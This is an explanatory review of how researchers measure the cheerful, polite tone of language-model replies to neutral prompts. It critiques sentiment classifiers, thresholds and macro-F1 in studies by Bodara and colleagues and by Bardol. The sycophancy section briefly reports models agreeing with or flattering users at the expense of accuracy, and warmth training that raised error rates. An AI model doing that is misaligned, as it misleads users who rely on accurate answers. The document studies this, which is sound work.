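# Positive and polite tone in language-model replies to neutral prompts: how it is measured and what causes it

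## What tone skew means and what a test must separate

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to written requests. The models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude tend to be courteous, upbeat and quick to compliment, and often quick to add a caution, even when the request calls for no particular tone. *Bias Beneath the Tone* (Bodara, Mushfiq and Siddiqui, 2025) describes such replies as "overly polite, cheerful, or cautious even when neutrality is expected". Developers want some of this. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, describes the intended default style as warm, empathetic and helpful.

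A cheerful tone is easier to notice than to explain. A reply may seem cheerful because of the model's training, the user's wording, or a cheerful subject, or because a scoring program labels ordinary text as cheerful. A test of default tone must separate these causes, which requires an exact definition of tone.

### Tone and its neighbours

Suppose someone types "Does coffee improve concentration?" and nothing else. Here are three invented replies.

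- Plain: "Yes. Caffeine improves attention for a few hours in most people, though less in regular drinkers."
- Cheerful: "Good news for coffee lovers: yes! Caffeine gives most people a lovely lift in attention for a few hours, though regular drinkers will notice it less."
- Hedged: "It seems that it may. Caffeine appears to improve attention for a few hours in most people, though perhaps less in regular drinkers."

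All three replies give the same facts and lean the same way, but they differ in tone, the attitude a reply conveys through its wording, apart from the facts or position it states. The hedged reply is a borderline case because hedging, which is wording that weakens the speaker's commitment to a claim, can also be informative. If the evidence on coffee were shaky, "may" would be information that a good reply needs. Hedging counts as tone only to the extent that it exceeds the real uncertainty.

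Stance is whether a reply affirms or denies the claim in question. Asked whether coffee cures a hangover, a model might reply, "I'm sorry, I wish I had better news for you this morning, but no, it won't. Water and a nap should help, and I hope you feel better soon." The stance is negative and the tone is warm. A reply can also affirm a claim curtly, as in "Yes, obviously." Political scientists met this problem before chat assistants existed, because they used to infer people's opinions from the emotional tone of their posts. Burnham (2023), in *Stance Detection*, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which opposes Trump in delighted words.

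Burnham defines sentiment as emotional valence, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Valence is close to tone, and many studies use it as a stand-in, but the two differ when the subject is itself positive or negative. A program that counts unhappy words will give a lower sentiment score to a kind reply about a bereavement because it contains "death" and "grief", and to the hangover reply because it contains "sorry".

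"Polite" is a poor label by itself because linguists distinguish two kinds of politeness. Positive politeness builds rapport through compliments and expressions of interest, while negative politeness uses hedging and indirectness to avoid imposing on the listener. The cheerful coffee reply leans towards the first and the hedged one towards the second. A study that finds models "more polite" than people may have found either kind, or both.

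Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. None of the coffee replies can be agreeing too readily, since the user has stated no belief. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) uses an arithmetic example to distinguish three behaviors. If a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, agreeing is sycophantic agreement. Agreeing with a correct claim is genuine agreement. Telling the user "You are fantastic" is sycophantic praise, whether or not the claim is correct.

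Measures of sycophancy sometimes count warmth as sycophancy. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) took comments from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, keeping only those that answered yes. They had a language model rewrite each comment to acknowledge the poster's point of view while keeping the verdict. The rewrites kept the verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as markedly more sycophantic on four existing indicators, including validation and positivity. By the definition used here, the rewrites are warmer but no more sycophantic. Warmth and sycophancy can still be causally linked. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that training for warmth raised error rates, and raised them more when the user had stated a belief.

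### Tone skew depends on the reference level

A neutral prompt is a request that asks for no tone and carries no emotional wording of its own. Tone skew is the average tone of a model's replies to neutral prompts minus a reference level, which is whatever tone one chooses to compare with:

tone skew = (mean tone of replies to neutral prompts) − (reference level)

Tone skew is easy to calculate once a reference is chosen, but the choice of reference can change both its size and its sign. Suppose a model's replies to neutral prompts average 7.0 on a scale from 0 (hostile) to 10 (effusive). Against the midpoint of the scale, their skew is +2.0. If ordinary people who answer the same questions average 5.5, the skew is +1.5. Customer-service staff might average 7.5, and against them the same replies are slightly cool, with a skew of −0.5.

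The midpoint is a poor guide to how people write. Dodds, Clark and colleagues (2014), in *Human language reveals a universal positivity bias*, collected the most common words from 24 bodies of text in ten languages, including books, news, song lyrics and tweets. They had native speakers rate each word from 1 (saddest) to 9 (happiest), with 5 as neutral. The median word scored above 5 in all 24. Dodds and colleagues add that individual texts can still be gloomy. Even so, a model that reproduced human vocabulary exactly would tend to look positive relative to the midpoint, and a researcher might wrongly attribute this to the model when it is a property of the language.

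Comparing model text with human text is better, but it requires choosing which people and what kind of writing to compare. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) surveyed 44 studies that make this comparison. Those that examined neutrality found model text more neutral in sentiment than human text, despite models' reputation for cheerfulness. The findings conflict on whether model text is also more positive or more negative. Model-written news articles expressed less fear and anger than journalists' articles, but model-written hotel reviews were more emotional than guests' reviews. The survey is good evidence that the direction of a skew can change with the genre, but weak evidence about current assistants, because more than half of the studies used GPT-3.5, which is several generations old.

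Isley and colleagues used an explicit reference point. They set zero at the average top-ranked human comment on their Reddit forum and measured in standard deviations from there. This makes the result easy to interpret, as long as readers remember that commenters on that forum can be harsh and that a model scoring zero would be as blunt as they are.

### Why a neutral prompt is hard to guarantee

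The coffee question looks neutral, but it contains the word "improve", which an affirmative reply will probably repeat. "Does coffee disturb sleep?" is equally neutral in tone, but an affirmative reply to it will score lower on any instrument that counts happy and unhappy words. A set of prompts that each seem neutral can therefore still lean positive or negative overall.

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on political propositions before the 2026 Swedish election. None of them gave mostly opposing replies on any issue that the prompt framed neutrally. The models may have a built-in inclination to agree, but the result could equally come from how the researchers worded and selected the propositions, as they point out. The study concerns stance, but the same ambiguity applies to tone.

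The answer format also affects replies. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models the same questions as a neutral choice between A and B and as yes-or-no questions. In English, switching to yes-or-no raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Both formats would pass as neutral in most experiments. Genre can also imply a tone. A request for a birthday message doesn't specify one, but most people wouldn't call a flat reply unbiased. One wording per question is therefore weak evidence, and only 9 of the 44 studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used more than one.

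There is also the system prompt, which is text that a company places ahead of the user's message and that the user never sees. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company's Claude apps begin every conversation with one, but updates to it do not apply to the API (which programmers use to send requests directly to the model), and some versions remain unpublished. One published version, in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), instructs the model to use "a warm tone", keep disclaimers and caveats brief, and avoid the words "genuinely" and "honestly".

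So even if the coffee question is neutral, the model may receive it after an explicit request for warmth. A test of the app measures the model and the system prompt together, and a repeat of the test a few months later may involve different instructions. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared this prompt with its predecessor and found that the line about brief caveats was new. Anyone who counted hedges in the app's replies before and after that edit could have wrongly attributed a difference to the model. Testing through the API with no system prompt removes this source of tone, but most users never use the model that way.

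### A simple additive model

It helps to write the possible sources of tone as a sum. For one reply from one model, on one topic, to a user writing in one tone:

measured tone = overall mean + model effect + topic effect + user-tone effect + interaction + instrument error

The overall mean is the average over every reply in the experiment. The model effect is how far a model's average is above or below that mean, and the topic and user-tone effects are defined the same way. The interaction is how much models differ in how strongly they react to the user's tone. Instrument error is the gap between the score and the tone a careful human reader would find. The sum leaves out some possibilities, such as a model that turns solemn only on medical topics, but it is enough to show which effects an experiment can separate.

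In an invented experiment, two models and a group of people answer the same questions, each written in a negative, a neutral and a positive tone. The instrument scores their replies on the same scale from 0 to 10, and we assume for now that it makes no errors.

| | Negative user | Neutral user | Positive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Model B | 5.8 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Average of A and B | 5.9 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
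| People | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The overall mean for the two models is 6.5. Model A averages 7.0, so its model effect is +0.5, and model B's is −0.5. The user-tone effects are −0.6, 0 and +0.6. For model A and a positive user, these terms add up to 6.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 7.6. The table shows 8.0, and the remaining 0.4 is the interaction, which arises because model A's tone varies more with the user's tone than the two-model average does. Topic does not affect these comparisons because both models answered the same questions.

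Compared with people, model A has a skew of +1.5 in the neutral column. Its tone responsiveness, the change in reply tone when only the tone of the user's wording changes, is 8.0 − 6.0 = 2.0 points from negative to positive users, the same as for people. Model A stays 1.5 points warmer than people whether the user is negative, neutral or positive. Showing that a model's tone follows the user's therefore does not rule out a constant skew.

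Model B has a smaller skew, +0.5, but hardly reacts to the user's tone. With a negative user it is 1.3 points warmer than people, and with a positive user it is 0.3 points cooler. An experiment with only neutral prompts would miss this and rank Model B as the more human-like of the two.

To measure responsiveness, a researcher has to change the user's tone while keeping the content the same. Bardol (2025), in *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly*, does this by comparing each emotional version of a question with a neutral one. A tone-conditioned prompt, which tells the model to write in a stated tone, instead tests whether the model can follow a style instruction. Models can also differ in how they react to users. Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *No Universal Courtesy*, varied the politeness of prompts and found that reply quality shifted most for Llama, by 11.5%, while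 GPT was steadier under hostile wording. They scored quality, not tone, but their results show the same kind of interaction between the model and the user's tone.

Random error in the instrument matters little because it averages out over many replies. A constant error, such as a program adding half a point to every score, cancels when the same program scores both models and people, but remains in full when the reference is the midpoint of the scale. An error that depends on who wrote the reply is more damaging. If an instrument gives longer replies higher scores and model A writes longer replies, the resulting increase in its scores looks exactly like a model effect.

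*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows how easily this is missed, using simulated ratings for which the right answer is known. Three simulated language models graded 120 pieces of writing for appropriateness, with four wordings of the instructions and five repeats of each. The repeats agreed almost perfectly, at .91 to .94 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. But repeating one grader with one wording cannot show whether another grader would have ranked the texts differently. The variance from real differences between texts was 1.089, and the variance from everything that changes their ranking was 0.386, so the reliability of a single rating was 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.386) = .74. Five repeats raised that only to .78, whereas four ratings spread over two graders and two wordings gave .88. Kishore also added a bias towards longer texts, worth 0.23 points per standard deviation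 of length. The usual checks on reliability and agreement with people missed this bias, and only a direct test for length detected it.

The problem can be worse in real data. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge whether replies were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the instructions for under 0.5%. Collecting more replies does not reduce this kind of error and only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong estimate.

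### Four kinds of instrument

Word lists are the oldest and most transparent method. Each word has a fixed score, and a text's score is the average over its words, weighted by how often each occurs. Dodds and colleagues built their list from about fifty human ratings per word and made it more sensitive by excluding words near neutral. The list doesn't account for context, so for *Moby Dick* they had to remove "cried", which mostly means "shouted" in the novel, and "Coffin", which is a surname. VADER, a popular list with added rules for negation and emphasis, has much of the same weakness.

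Classifiers trained on labelled examples can learn combinations of words, but they also learn patterns specific to those examples. If the examples are film reviews, few of them will resemble advice about coffee.

LLM judges are language models that label or compare replies according to written instructions. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) told a judge to ignore correctness and pick each reply's dominant tone from six labels, such as "supportive and empathetic", "neutral and professional" and "moralizing". The judge labeled the two speech models they tested, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal, mostly neutral and professional on harmless questions. This is evidence against the idea that every model is effusive by default, although allowing only one label per reply would hide a friendly opening on an otherwise dry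 answer. A human annotator, one of the co-authors, matched the judge's tone labels 92% of the time in one set of tasks and 64% in another, a difference that a single agreement figure would have hidden. Different judges can also score the same text differently. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven models score the same texts for several qualities and found that only 13% of the variance in integrity scores came from the texts.

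Human annotation measures tone most directly, since tone is something readers perceive. It is slow and expensive, and readers differ, so each text needs several of them. Its most practical use is to check the other three methods. Isley and colleagues did this for receptiveness. An existing program that counts words and phrases correlated with human ratings at 0.34, while their LLM-based score reached 0.48, which still leaves most of the variation in human ratings unexplained.

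### How an assistant acquires its manner

Training begins with a base model, which learns only to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Given the coffee question, a base model might answer it, or might continue with four more questions as if the text were a quiz. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer usually starts by training it on example conversations, from which it learns style as well as content. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two replies, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict their choices as a score. The developer then trains the assistant to produce replies that score highly.

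Each stage of training can make a model's tone more positive. The pretraining text may lean positive, as the word ratings of Dodds and colleagues suggest. The example conversations may be courteous because their writers were told to be. The people who compare replies may prefer warmth, and the reward model may exaggerate that preference. These causes would all have similar effects on the final model, so examining that model alone cannot establish whether its cheerfulness comes from RLHF, as is commonly claimed.

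The natural test is to measure the same model before and after post-training, though a related study suggests that the base model will not be neutral. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models to rate, from −50 to +50, how good or bad it would feel to win or lose small sums. Most of the post-trained models rated gains as more intense than equal losses, whereas people in the same task rate them about equally. The one base model in the study, Llama 3.1 405B, did too: its ratings averaged about +41 for a £5 gain and −32 for a £5 loss. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary, and it concerns ratings of imagined outcomes, not the tone of replies. The asymmetry also largely disappeared in the two models that they asked to rate all the outcomes in a single prompt, so what looks like a model's disposition depends partly on how the researcher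 asks the question.

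## Neutral and tone-conditioned dialogues written by models

The simplest way to test for a default tone is to have models write without tone instructions and score the result. Bodara and colleagues did this in December 2025, and also had the models write dialogues in a stated tone for comparison. They concluded that even neutral prompts yield "consistently polite or positive framings", and that the cause is the model's style, not the user. That may well be true, but the reported scores mostly measure how well one classifier reproduces another's output.

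### How the study worked

Several models, including ChatGPT and Google's open model Gemma, wrote two sets of short exchanges between a user and an assistant. The prompts for the first set contained no emotional instructions, while the tone-conditioned prompts for the second told the model to be positive or negative. Topics included productivity, finance, health and news. The paper does not give the wording of the prompts, the model versions or the number of exchanges, so nobody could repeat the experiment exactly.

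Bodara and colleagues then converted the replies to lower case, reduced words to their dictionary forms, removed "extraneous symbols" and dropped replies shorter than three tokens or longer than 200 (a token is a word or a piece of one). In their description, these steps come before the scoring. If the symbols included exclamation marks and emoji, removing them also removed some of the tone the study was meant to measure.

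The labels came from DistilBERT, a small language model distilled from a larger one called BERT. This version was trained further on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences marked positive or negative. Researchers call such machine-made labels weak labels because they are easy to produce in large numbers but nobody has checked them one by one.

DistilBERT gives each reply a probability p of being positive and a probability 1 − p of being negative. Its confidence is the larger of the two. Bodara and colleagues labeled a reply positive or negative only if the confidence reached a threshold, and they tried thresholds of 0.60 and 0.85. A reply with p = 0.70 is labeled positive at 0.60 but not at 0.85.

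In the last stage they trained simpler classifiers to predict DistilBERT's labels from the words of each reply, using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing. The main input was TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts the words in a reply and gives more weight to words that few other replies contain. In its basic form,

weight of a word = (its count in the reply) × log(number of replies / number of replies that contain it)

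A logistic regression multiplies each word's weight by a learned coefficient, adds the results to get a score s, and converts s into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). A linear support vector machine (SVM) also adds up weighted words, but its coefficients leave the widest possible gap between positive and negative replies. The ensemble, which averages the two models' probabilities, gave the best overall balance of precision and recall, slightly ahead of two neural networks.

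### What macro-F1 measures

At the 0.60 threshold, the classifiers had accuracy above 0.96 but macro-F1 of only 0.66 to 0.80. At 0.85, macro-F1 rose to between 0.84 and 0.92. Accuracy here is the share of test replies that a classifier labels the same way DistilBERT did.

Macro-F1 starts from two quantities for each label. Precision is the share of the classifier's "negative" labels, say, that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly negative replies that it finds. F1 combines them:

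F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 over the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Take an invented test set of 1,000 replies, of which DistilBERT has labelled 950 positive and 50 negative:

| | Second classifier: positive | Second classifier: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT: positive | 945 | 5 | 950 |
| DistilBERT: negative | 35 | 15 | 50 |

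Accuracy is (945 + 15) / 1,000 = 0.96. For the positive label, precision is 945/980 = 0.964 and recall is 945/950 = 0.995, which gives an F1 of 0.979. For the negative label, precision is 15/20 = 0.75 and recall is 15/50 = 0.30, which gives an F1 of 0.429. The average of the two F1 scores, called macro-F1, is 0.70. The classifier misses most of the negative replies, but this barely lowers accuracy because there are so few of them. A program that always answered "positive" would reach an accuracy of 0.95 and a macro-F1 of 0.49.

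This example falls within the reported range, and almost any two-label result in that range must resemble it. Accuracy above 0.96 means that errors make up less than 4% of the test set. With so few errors, macro-F1 can be 0.80 or less only if the rarer label's F1 is about 0.62 or less. That limits the replies correctly given the rarer label to about 3.3% of the set. Even if DistilBERT also gave that label to every reply it got wrong, the label would cover only about 7% of the replies. So if DistilBERT used two labels, it gave one of them to at least about 93% of the test replies.

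Macro-F1 does not measure whether replies lean positive or negative, so a score of 0.70 is not proof of a cheerful default. The score would stay the same if "positive" and "negative" were swapped throughout the table, and a set of uniformly gloomy replies would also produce it.

The number of labels is also uncertain. Bodara and colleagues name three (positive, negative and neutral), but their formula for the ensemble has only two classes. If "neutral" means confidence below 0.60, it covers only replies with p between 0.40 and 0.60, which may be very few. Suppose a test set has 485 positive, 485 negative and 30 neutral replies, and the second classifier gets every positive and negative reply right but labels half of the neutral ones positive and half negative. Its accuracy is 0.97, but its F1 scores are 0.985 for positive, 0.985 for negative and 0 for neutral, which average 0.66. That average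 matches the bottom of the reported range, even though the classifier favors neither positive nor negative.

The share of each label would settle the question, but the paper does not report it in the text or in its two figures, which show the workflow and macro-F1 scores. The only clue is indirect: Bodara and colleagues describe the second set as balanced and say that the tone-conditioned replies behaved as expected. If the scores at the lower threshold include that set, an even split between two labels is arithmetically impossible, and a small, poorly recognised neutral class becomes the likelier explanation.

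The abstract cites the top score of 0.92 as evidence that tone bias is "systematic, measurable". The score shows that DistilBERT's labels follow regular patterns in vocabulary, but if DistilBERT wrongly labels an apology as negative, the second classifier is scored as correct for giving the same label. The method also cannot detect a completely uniform tone. A courtesy that opens every reply cannot help a classifier distinguish replies, and if every reply were positive, there would be only one label and nothing to classify.

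### Why a higher threshold gives a higher score

Bodara and colleagues take the rise in macro-F1 at the 0.85 threshold as confirmation that tone bias becomes clearer "when ambiguous samples are excluded". Excluding these samples would raise the score even without a bias, because the remaining ones are easier to classify. If low-confidence replies were instead labelled neutral, the neutral band would widen from 0.40–0.60 to 0.15–0.85. Neutral would then no longer be a rare label, which alone could raise macro-F1.

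Discarding replies can also make the rest look skewed. If 700 of 1,000 replies are plain, 240 clearly warm and 60 clearly cold, and the threshold removes exactly the plain ones, 80% of the remaining replies are warm, compared with 24% of the original replies. A study of whether models are neutral by default therefore needs to keep the neutral replies.

High confidence does not guarantee a correct label. *Information Flow and Market Risk* (2026) found that 34.5% of the labels that ModernFinBERT, a sentiment classifier for financial text, assigned with confidence of 0.90 or more disagreed with labels assigned blind. Accuracy increased with confidence, so a confidence threshold is useful for choosing which labels to check first, but it is a poor substitute for checking them.

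### A film-review classifier as a judge of tone

The quality of the labels depends on DistilBERT's training data, SST-2. Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, started from 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews. Crowd workers rated the sentences, and the phrases within them, on a slider from very negative to very positive. Socher and colleagues noticed that many of the sentences could count as neutral, but SST-2 has no neutral class. According to *Interpreting Sentiment Composition with Latent Semantic Tree* (2023), it reduces the original five classes to two, and the version that includes phrases uses only the non-neutral ones for training.

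A classifier with this training has had no examples of neutral text to learn from, so "neutral" can only mean that it favours neither "positive" nor "negative" strongly. Plain statements usually get a strong score one way or the other. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave short factual sentences such as "The company is Australian" to BERT and RoBERTa, two larger relatives of DistilBERT, both trained on SST-2. They counted an answer as neutral if the probability of "positive" was between one third and two thirds. BERT failed on 94.6% of the sentences and RoBERTa on 81.8%, despite accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8% on SST-2. Three commercial sentiment tools failed on at most 7.6%, so the task is not inherently hard. The neutral band at Bodara and colleagues' lower threshold is narrower than the one in this test, and would have counted even fewer plain sentences as neutral.

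Bodara and colleagues don't say which copy of DistilBERT they used. The model card for a widely available one, Hugging Face's *DistilBERT base uncased finetuned SST-2*, lists an accuracy of 91.3% and includes a warning about bias. For the sentence "This film was filmed in COUNTRY", the model's probability of "positive" is 0.89 if the country is France and 0.08 if it is Afghanistan. Neither version expresses any attitude, but both would pass the stricter threshold, the first as confidently positive and the second as confidently negative.

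*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether low confidence could flag text that is unlike a film review, using five other kinds of text, including newsgroup posts and image captions. A confidence cutoff strict enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar text would also have rejected, on average, 42.5% of the film reviews for DistilBERT and 33.0% for BERT. DistilBERT was therefore often as confident on unfamiliar text as on reviews. BERT's accuracy at classifying sentiment fell by only about four points when the test data changed from SST-2 to longer reviews by ordinary filmgoers, but those reviews were still opinions about films.

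Errors of this kind can also make replies look more negative than they are. In *SYNTHEVAL*, Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024) filled simple templates with different words and used the sentences to test a DistilBERT classifier trained on SST-2. It scored 91.0% on the standard benchmark but 0% on sentences of the form "I was blown away by this book", which it always labelled negative. It also scored 0% on "It isn't true that this book isn't nice" and about 6% on "I can't find anything awful to say about this book". Careful, polite writing often uses indirect praise like this, so a classifier could easily label a reply such as "I can't see anything wrong with your plan" as negative.

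The best evidence on how sentiment classifiers treat stock courtesies comes from software developers' online discussions, where "thanks" and "sorry" are common and often mean little. According to *A Benchmark Study on Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering Research* (2018), human raters label a "thank you" neutral when they take it as mere politeness and positive when they sense real gratitude, and classifiers can't reliably tell the two apart without further clues. In an example from *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Sentiment Detection Tools for Software Engineering* (2023), human raters labeled a sentence thanking someone for a quick response neutral, but the two best neural classifiers labeled it positive.

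The same study looked at about 2,700 sentences containing "thanks", "thank you" or "sorry". One BERT-based classifier mislabelled 36% to 38% of those from Jira, a system for tracking software projects, but under 10% of those from the code-sharing site GitHub and under 2% of those from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The researchers attribute the difference to the human labels, which treat thanks inconsistently in the Jira data. In one pair quoted in *An Empirical Study of the Effectiveness of an Ensemble* (2021), "Patch applied! Thanks." is labelled positive, while a longer message thanking a colleague for help is labelled neutral. These classifiers were trained differently from Bodara and colleagues' DistilBERT, so the error rates don't apply to it, but the ambiguity does because the courtesies themselves are ambiguous.

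Text can also be polite without being positive. *Polite Emotional Dialogue Acts for Conversational Analysis in Daily Dialog Data* (2021) found that most of the sad utterances in a collection of everyday dialogues were polite. A claim that replies are "polite or positive" therefore needs two measurements. *Can You be More Social?* (2020) measured both qualities in customer-service messages, using one classifier for politeness and another for positivity.

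### What happens with a neutral label

Scorers that must choose between good and bad may exaggerate the skew in model text, since scorers with a neutral class rate at least some kinds of model writing as mostly neutral. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed 12,933 answers about companies from three AI services, using a three-label classifier trained on tweets, which marked 91.85% of them as neutral. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) scored answers to programming questions and found that 97% of ChatGPT's were neutral, as were 96% of those by human users. For LLaMA-2, an open model from Meta, 79% were neutral and 20% were positive, which suggests that the scorer could detect a positive tone but rarely found one in ChatGPT's answers.

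These results don't refute Bodara and colleagues. Programming answers and company descriptions leave less room for warmth than health advice does, and the models differ. A three-class scorer can also overuse its neutral label. In *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026), two people labelled 41 of 279 app reviews neutral, while the classifier labelled 89 neutral. *DynaSent* (2020) also found that many of the "neutral" sentences in the full five-class film data contained mixed feelings or divided the raters. Still, the choice of labels can change the result from "consistently positive" to "nine-tenths neutral", so it deserves at least as much attention as the choice of model.

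Żatuchin also shows how hard it is to interpret lopsided labels after the fact. The classifier marked 36.5% of the English answers as negative, but only 0.7% of those in seven other languages. English was the only one of the eight languages in the classifier's documented sentiment training. The English answers may really have been more critical, or the classifier may have assigned non-neutral labels more readily in a language it was trained on. Żatuchin concludes that the scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Any excess of positive labels in the neutral dialogues would be ambiguous in the same way.

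### Was it the model or the user?

Bodara and colleagues attribute the tone to "model behaviour rather than user intent", but models wrote both sides of the conversations in their data. A model may well have written friendly lines for the user, in which case a friendly answer is partly a response to those lines. To rule this out, they would have had to fix the user's lines in advance or score them for tone as well, but they describe scoring only the assistant's replies.

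Writing a dialogue is also a different task from taking part in one. Bodara and colleagues set out to imitate exchanges with personal assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which have a familiar, obliging manner. A model writing such an exchange may reproduce that manner because it is typical of the genre, even if the model would answer a real user differently.

In the additive model, the user's tone, the topic, the language model and the labeller's errors all enter the same average. The study used several language models, which could have helped separate these effects, but the text does not report results for each one. The study also has no human answers to the same questions, so the reference level defaults to the point where DistilBERT switches from "negative" to "positive", which separates bad film reviews from good ones.

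Bodara and colleagues also report higher precision on factual topics such as finance, and "stronger bias and lower recall" on advice and opinion topics such as health and news. Lower recall means that the second classifier agreed less often with DistilBERT, which is not in itself a sign of tone. Their error analysis suggests another reason, since the replies hardest to classify were polite disagreements and cautionary advice, where positive words carry a negative message. As with the hangover reply, a single sentiment label can't record both a warm tone and a negative stance.

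### What the paired sets could show

The tone-conditioned dialogues are the most useful part of the design. They act as a check on the instrument, because a labeller that could not separate deliberately positive replies from deliberately negative ones would be worthless for detecting a subtler lean. They also supply two fixed points between which to place the neutral set. Let H be the share of positive labels among replies told to be positive, L the share among those told to be negative, and N the share in the neutral set. Then

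position of the neutral set = (N − L) / (H − L)

With invented shares of H = 95%, L = 10% and N = 80%, the position is (N − L)/(H − L) = 70/85 = 0.82, closer to the positive end. A constant labelling error cancels out here too. The halfway point still can't be treated as a neutral tone, because models may follow instructions to be positive more strongly than instructions to be negative. But the comparison would give some indication of the direction and size of any lean in tone, which macro-F1 can't, and it needs only counts the researchers must already have had.

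Another advantage of the linear classifiers is that anyone can read their coefficients. The text doesn't list the words that count most towards "positive", which would show whether the labels depend on compliments, stock offers of help, or topic words such as "healthy" and "savings".

For future work, Bodara and colleagues propose replacing the weak labels with a rubric and a reference set annotated by experts. This is the most important improvement, and Żatuchin describes a good method for it, in which several qualified people independently label a sample that covers every language, task and score class. They follow written rules and do not see the automatic scores. For assistant replies, the sample should include those that DistilBERT scored with low confidence, because any neutral replies it detected would be among them.

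Bodara and colleagues make two further proposals for studying cause. The first is to test real conversations with personal assistants, where people rather than models write the user's side. The second is to use "counterfactual" dialogues, which change one feature of an exchange and keep the rest, and so could measure tone responsiveness. They also plan tests in other languages and better detection of neutrality and hedging. They do not propose collecting human answers to the same questions. Without those answers, even perfect labels could not show whether the models are warmer than people.

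## The same question in neutral, positive and negative wording

Bardol's 2025 experiment comes close to the counterfactual dialogues that Bodara and colleagues propose. Bardol put the same 52 questions to GPT-4 in neutral, positive and negative wording, and concluded that the model tends to respond positively to negative prompts and seldom sounds very negative. However, the published figures are inconsistent, and the ratings behind them record whether GPT-4 said yes or no rather than its tone. Later studies with better measures suggest that replies change with the user's mood but often don't match it.

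### How the experiment worked

Bardol wrote each question by hand in neutral, positive and negative versions. One neutral version is "Does coffee improve concentration?" Bardol called this claim obvious in the positive version, which ends with "isn't it?", and dubious in the negative version, inviting GPT-4 to agree. Other questions concerned justice, gun control and whether AI can replace teachers. Bardol sent the 156 prompts to the March 2025 version of GPT-4 through the API, with no system prompt, and collected one reply to each.

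GPT-4 also rated its own replies. Every prompt told it to answer in at most 100 words, label the answer positive, negative or neutral, and state its confidence in that label from 0 to 1. Bardol checked a few ambiguous cases, fewer than five, and corrected them by hand. These are the results, with the number of replies that each percentage implies:

| User's wording | Neutral replies | Positive replies | Negative replies |
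|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 73.1% (38) | 15.4% (8) | 11.5% (6) |
| Negative | 53.8% (28) | 34.6% (18) | 11.5% (6) |
| Positive | 48.1% (25) | 50.0% (26) | 1.9% (1) |

Bardol proposes two explanations for these results. "Emotional rebound" is GPT-4's tendency to overcorrect when the user is negative. The evidence is that negative wording drew more than twice as many positive replies as neutral wording did. The "tone floor" is a lower limit on how negative GPT-4's replies become. Bardol suspects that RLHF causes both, because reward models may score comforting replies higher, but did not test this.

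The two ideas predict different patterns. If replies rebound, a colder user gets a warmer answer, so tone responsiveness is negative. If there is a floor, replies get colder as the user does, but only up to some point. Finding that point would require testing several degrees of negative wording, and Bardol tested only one.

### A probable error in one row

Adding up the table gives 91 neutral, 52 positive and 13 negative replies. Bardol's text gives 91, 44 and 21. The neutral totals match, so the only difference is eight replies that are positive in the table and negative in the text.

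The text also gives 14 negative replies to negative wording, where the table implies 6. If 14 is right and the extra eight come out of the positive column, leaving 10 there, the totals become 91, 44 and 21, which match the text without any change to the other two rows. The most likely explanation is therefore that the row for negative wording is wrong and should read 53.8% neutral, 19.2% positive and 26.9% negative.

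The evidence for emotional rebound depends on that row. With the corrected figures, negative wording more than doubles the share of negative replies, from 11.5% to 26.9%, but raises the share of positive replies only slightly, from 15.4% to 19.2%. GPT-4's labels would then shift in the same direction as the user's wording, roughly the opposite of a rebound.

Bardol's separate results for sensitive topics, such as justice and drugs, support the correction:

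| User's wording, sensitive topics | Neutral replies | Positive replies | Negative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| Negative | 33% | 0% | 67% |
| Positive | 60% | 40% | 0% |

A share of 8% requires at least 12 questions, since one reply out of 11 rounds to 9%. If the same questions appear in all three rows, as the design implies, at least eight replies to negative wording were negative (67% of 12). That is more than the six in the main table, even though that table covers every topic, but it is compatible with 14.

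The text and the table also disagree about neutral questions, which drew 49% positive replies and 10 negative ones according to the text, but 15.4% and 6 according to the table. According to the abstract, GPT-4 is "three times less likely" to respond negatively to negative wording than to neutral wording. But the two rates are equal in the published table, and with the corrected row, negative wording draws negative replies 2.3 times as often as neutral wording. Bardol has released the annotated replies, so a recount could show which figures are right.

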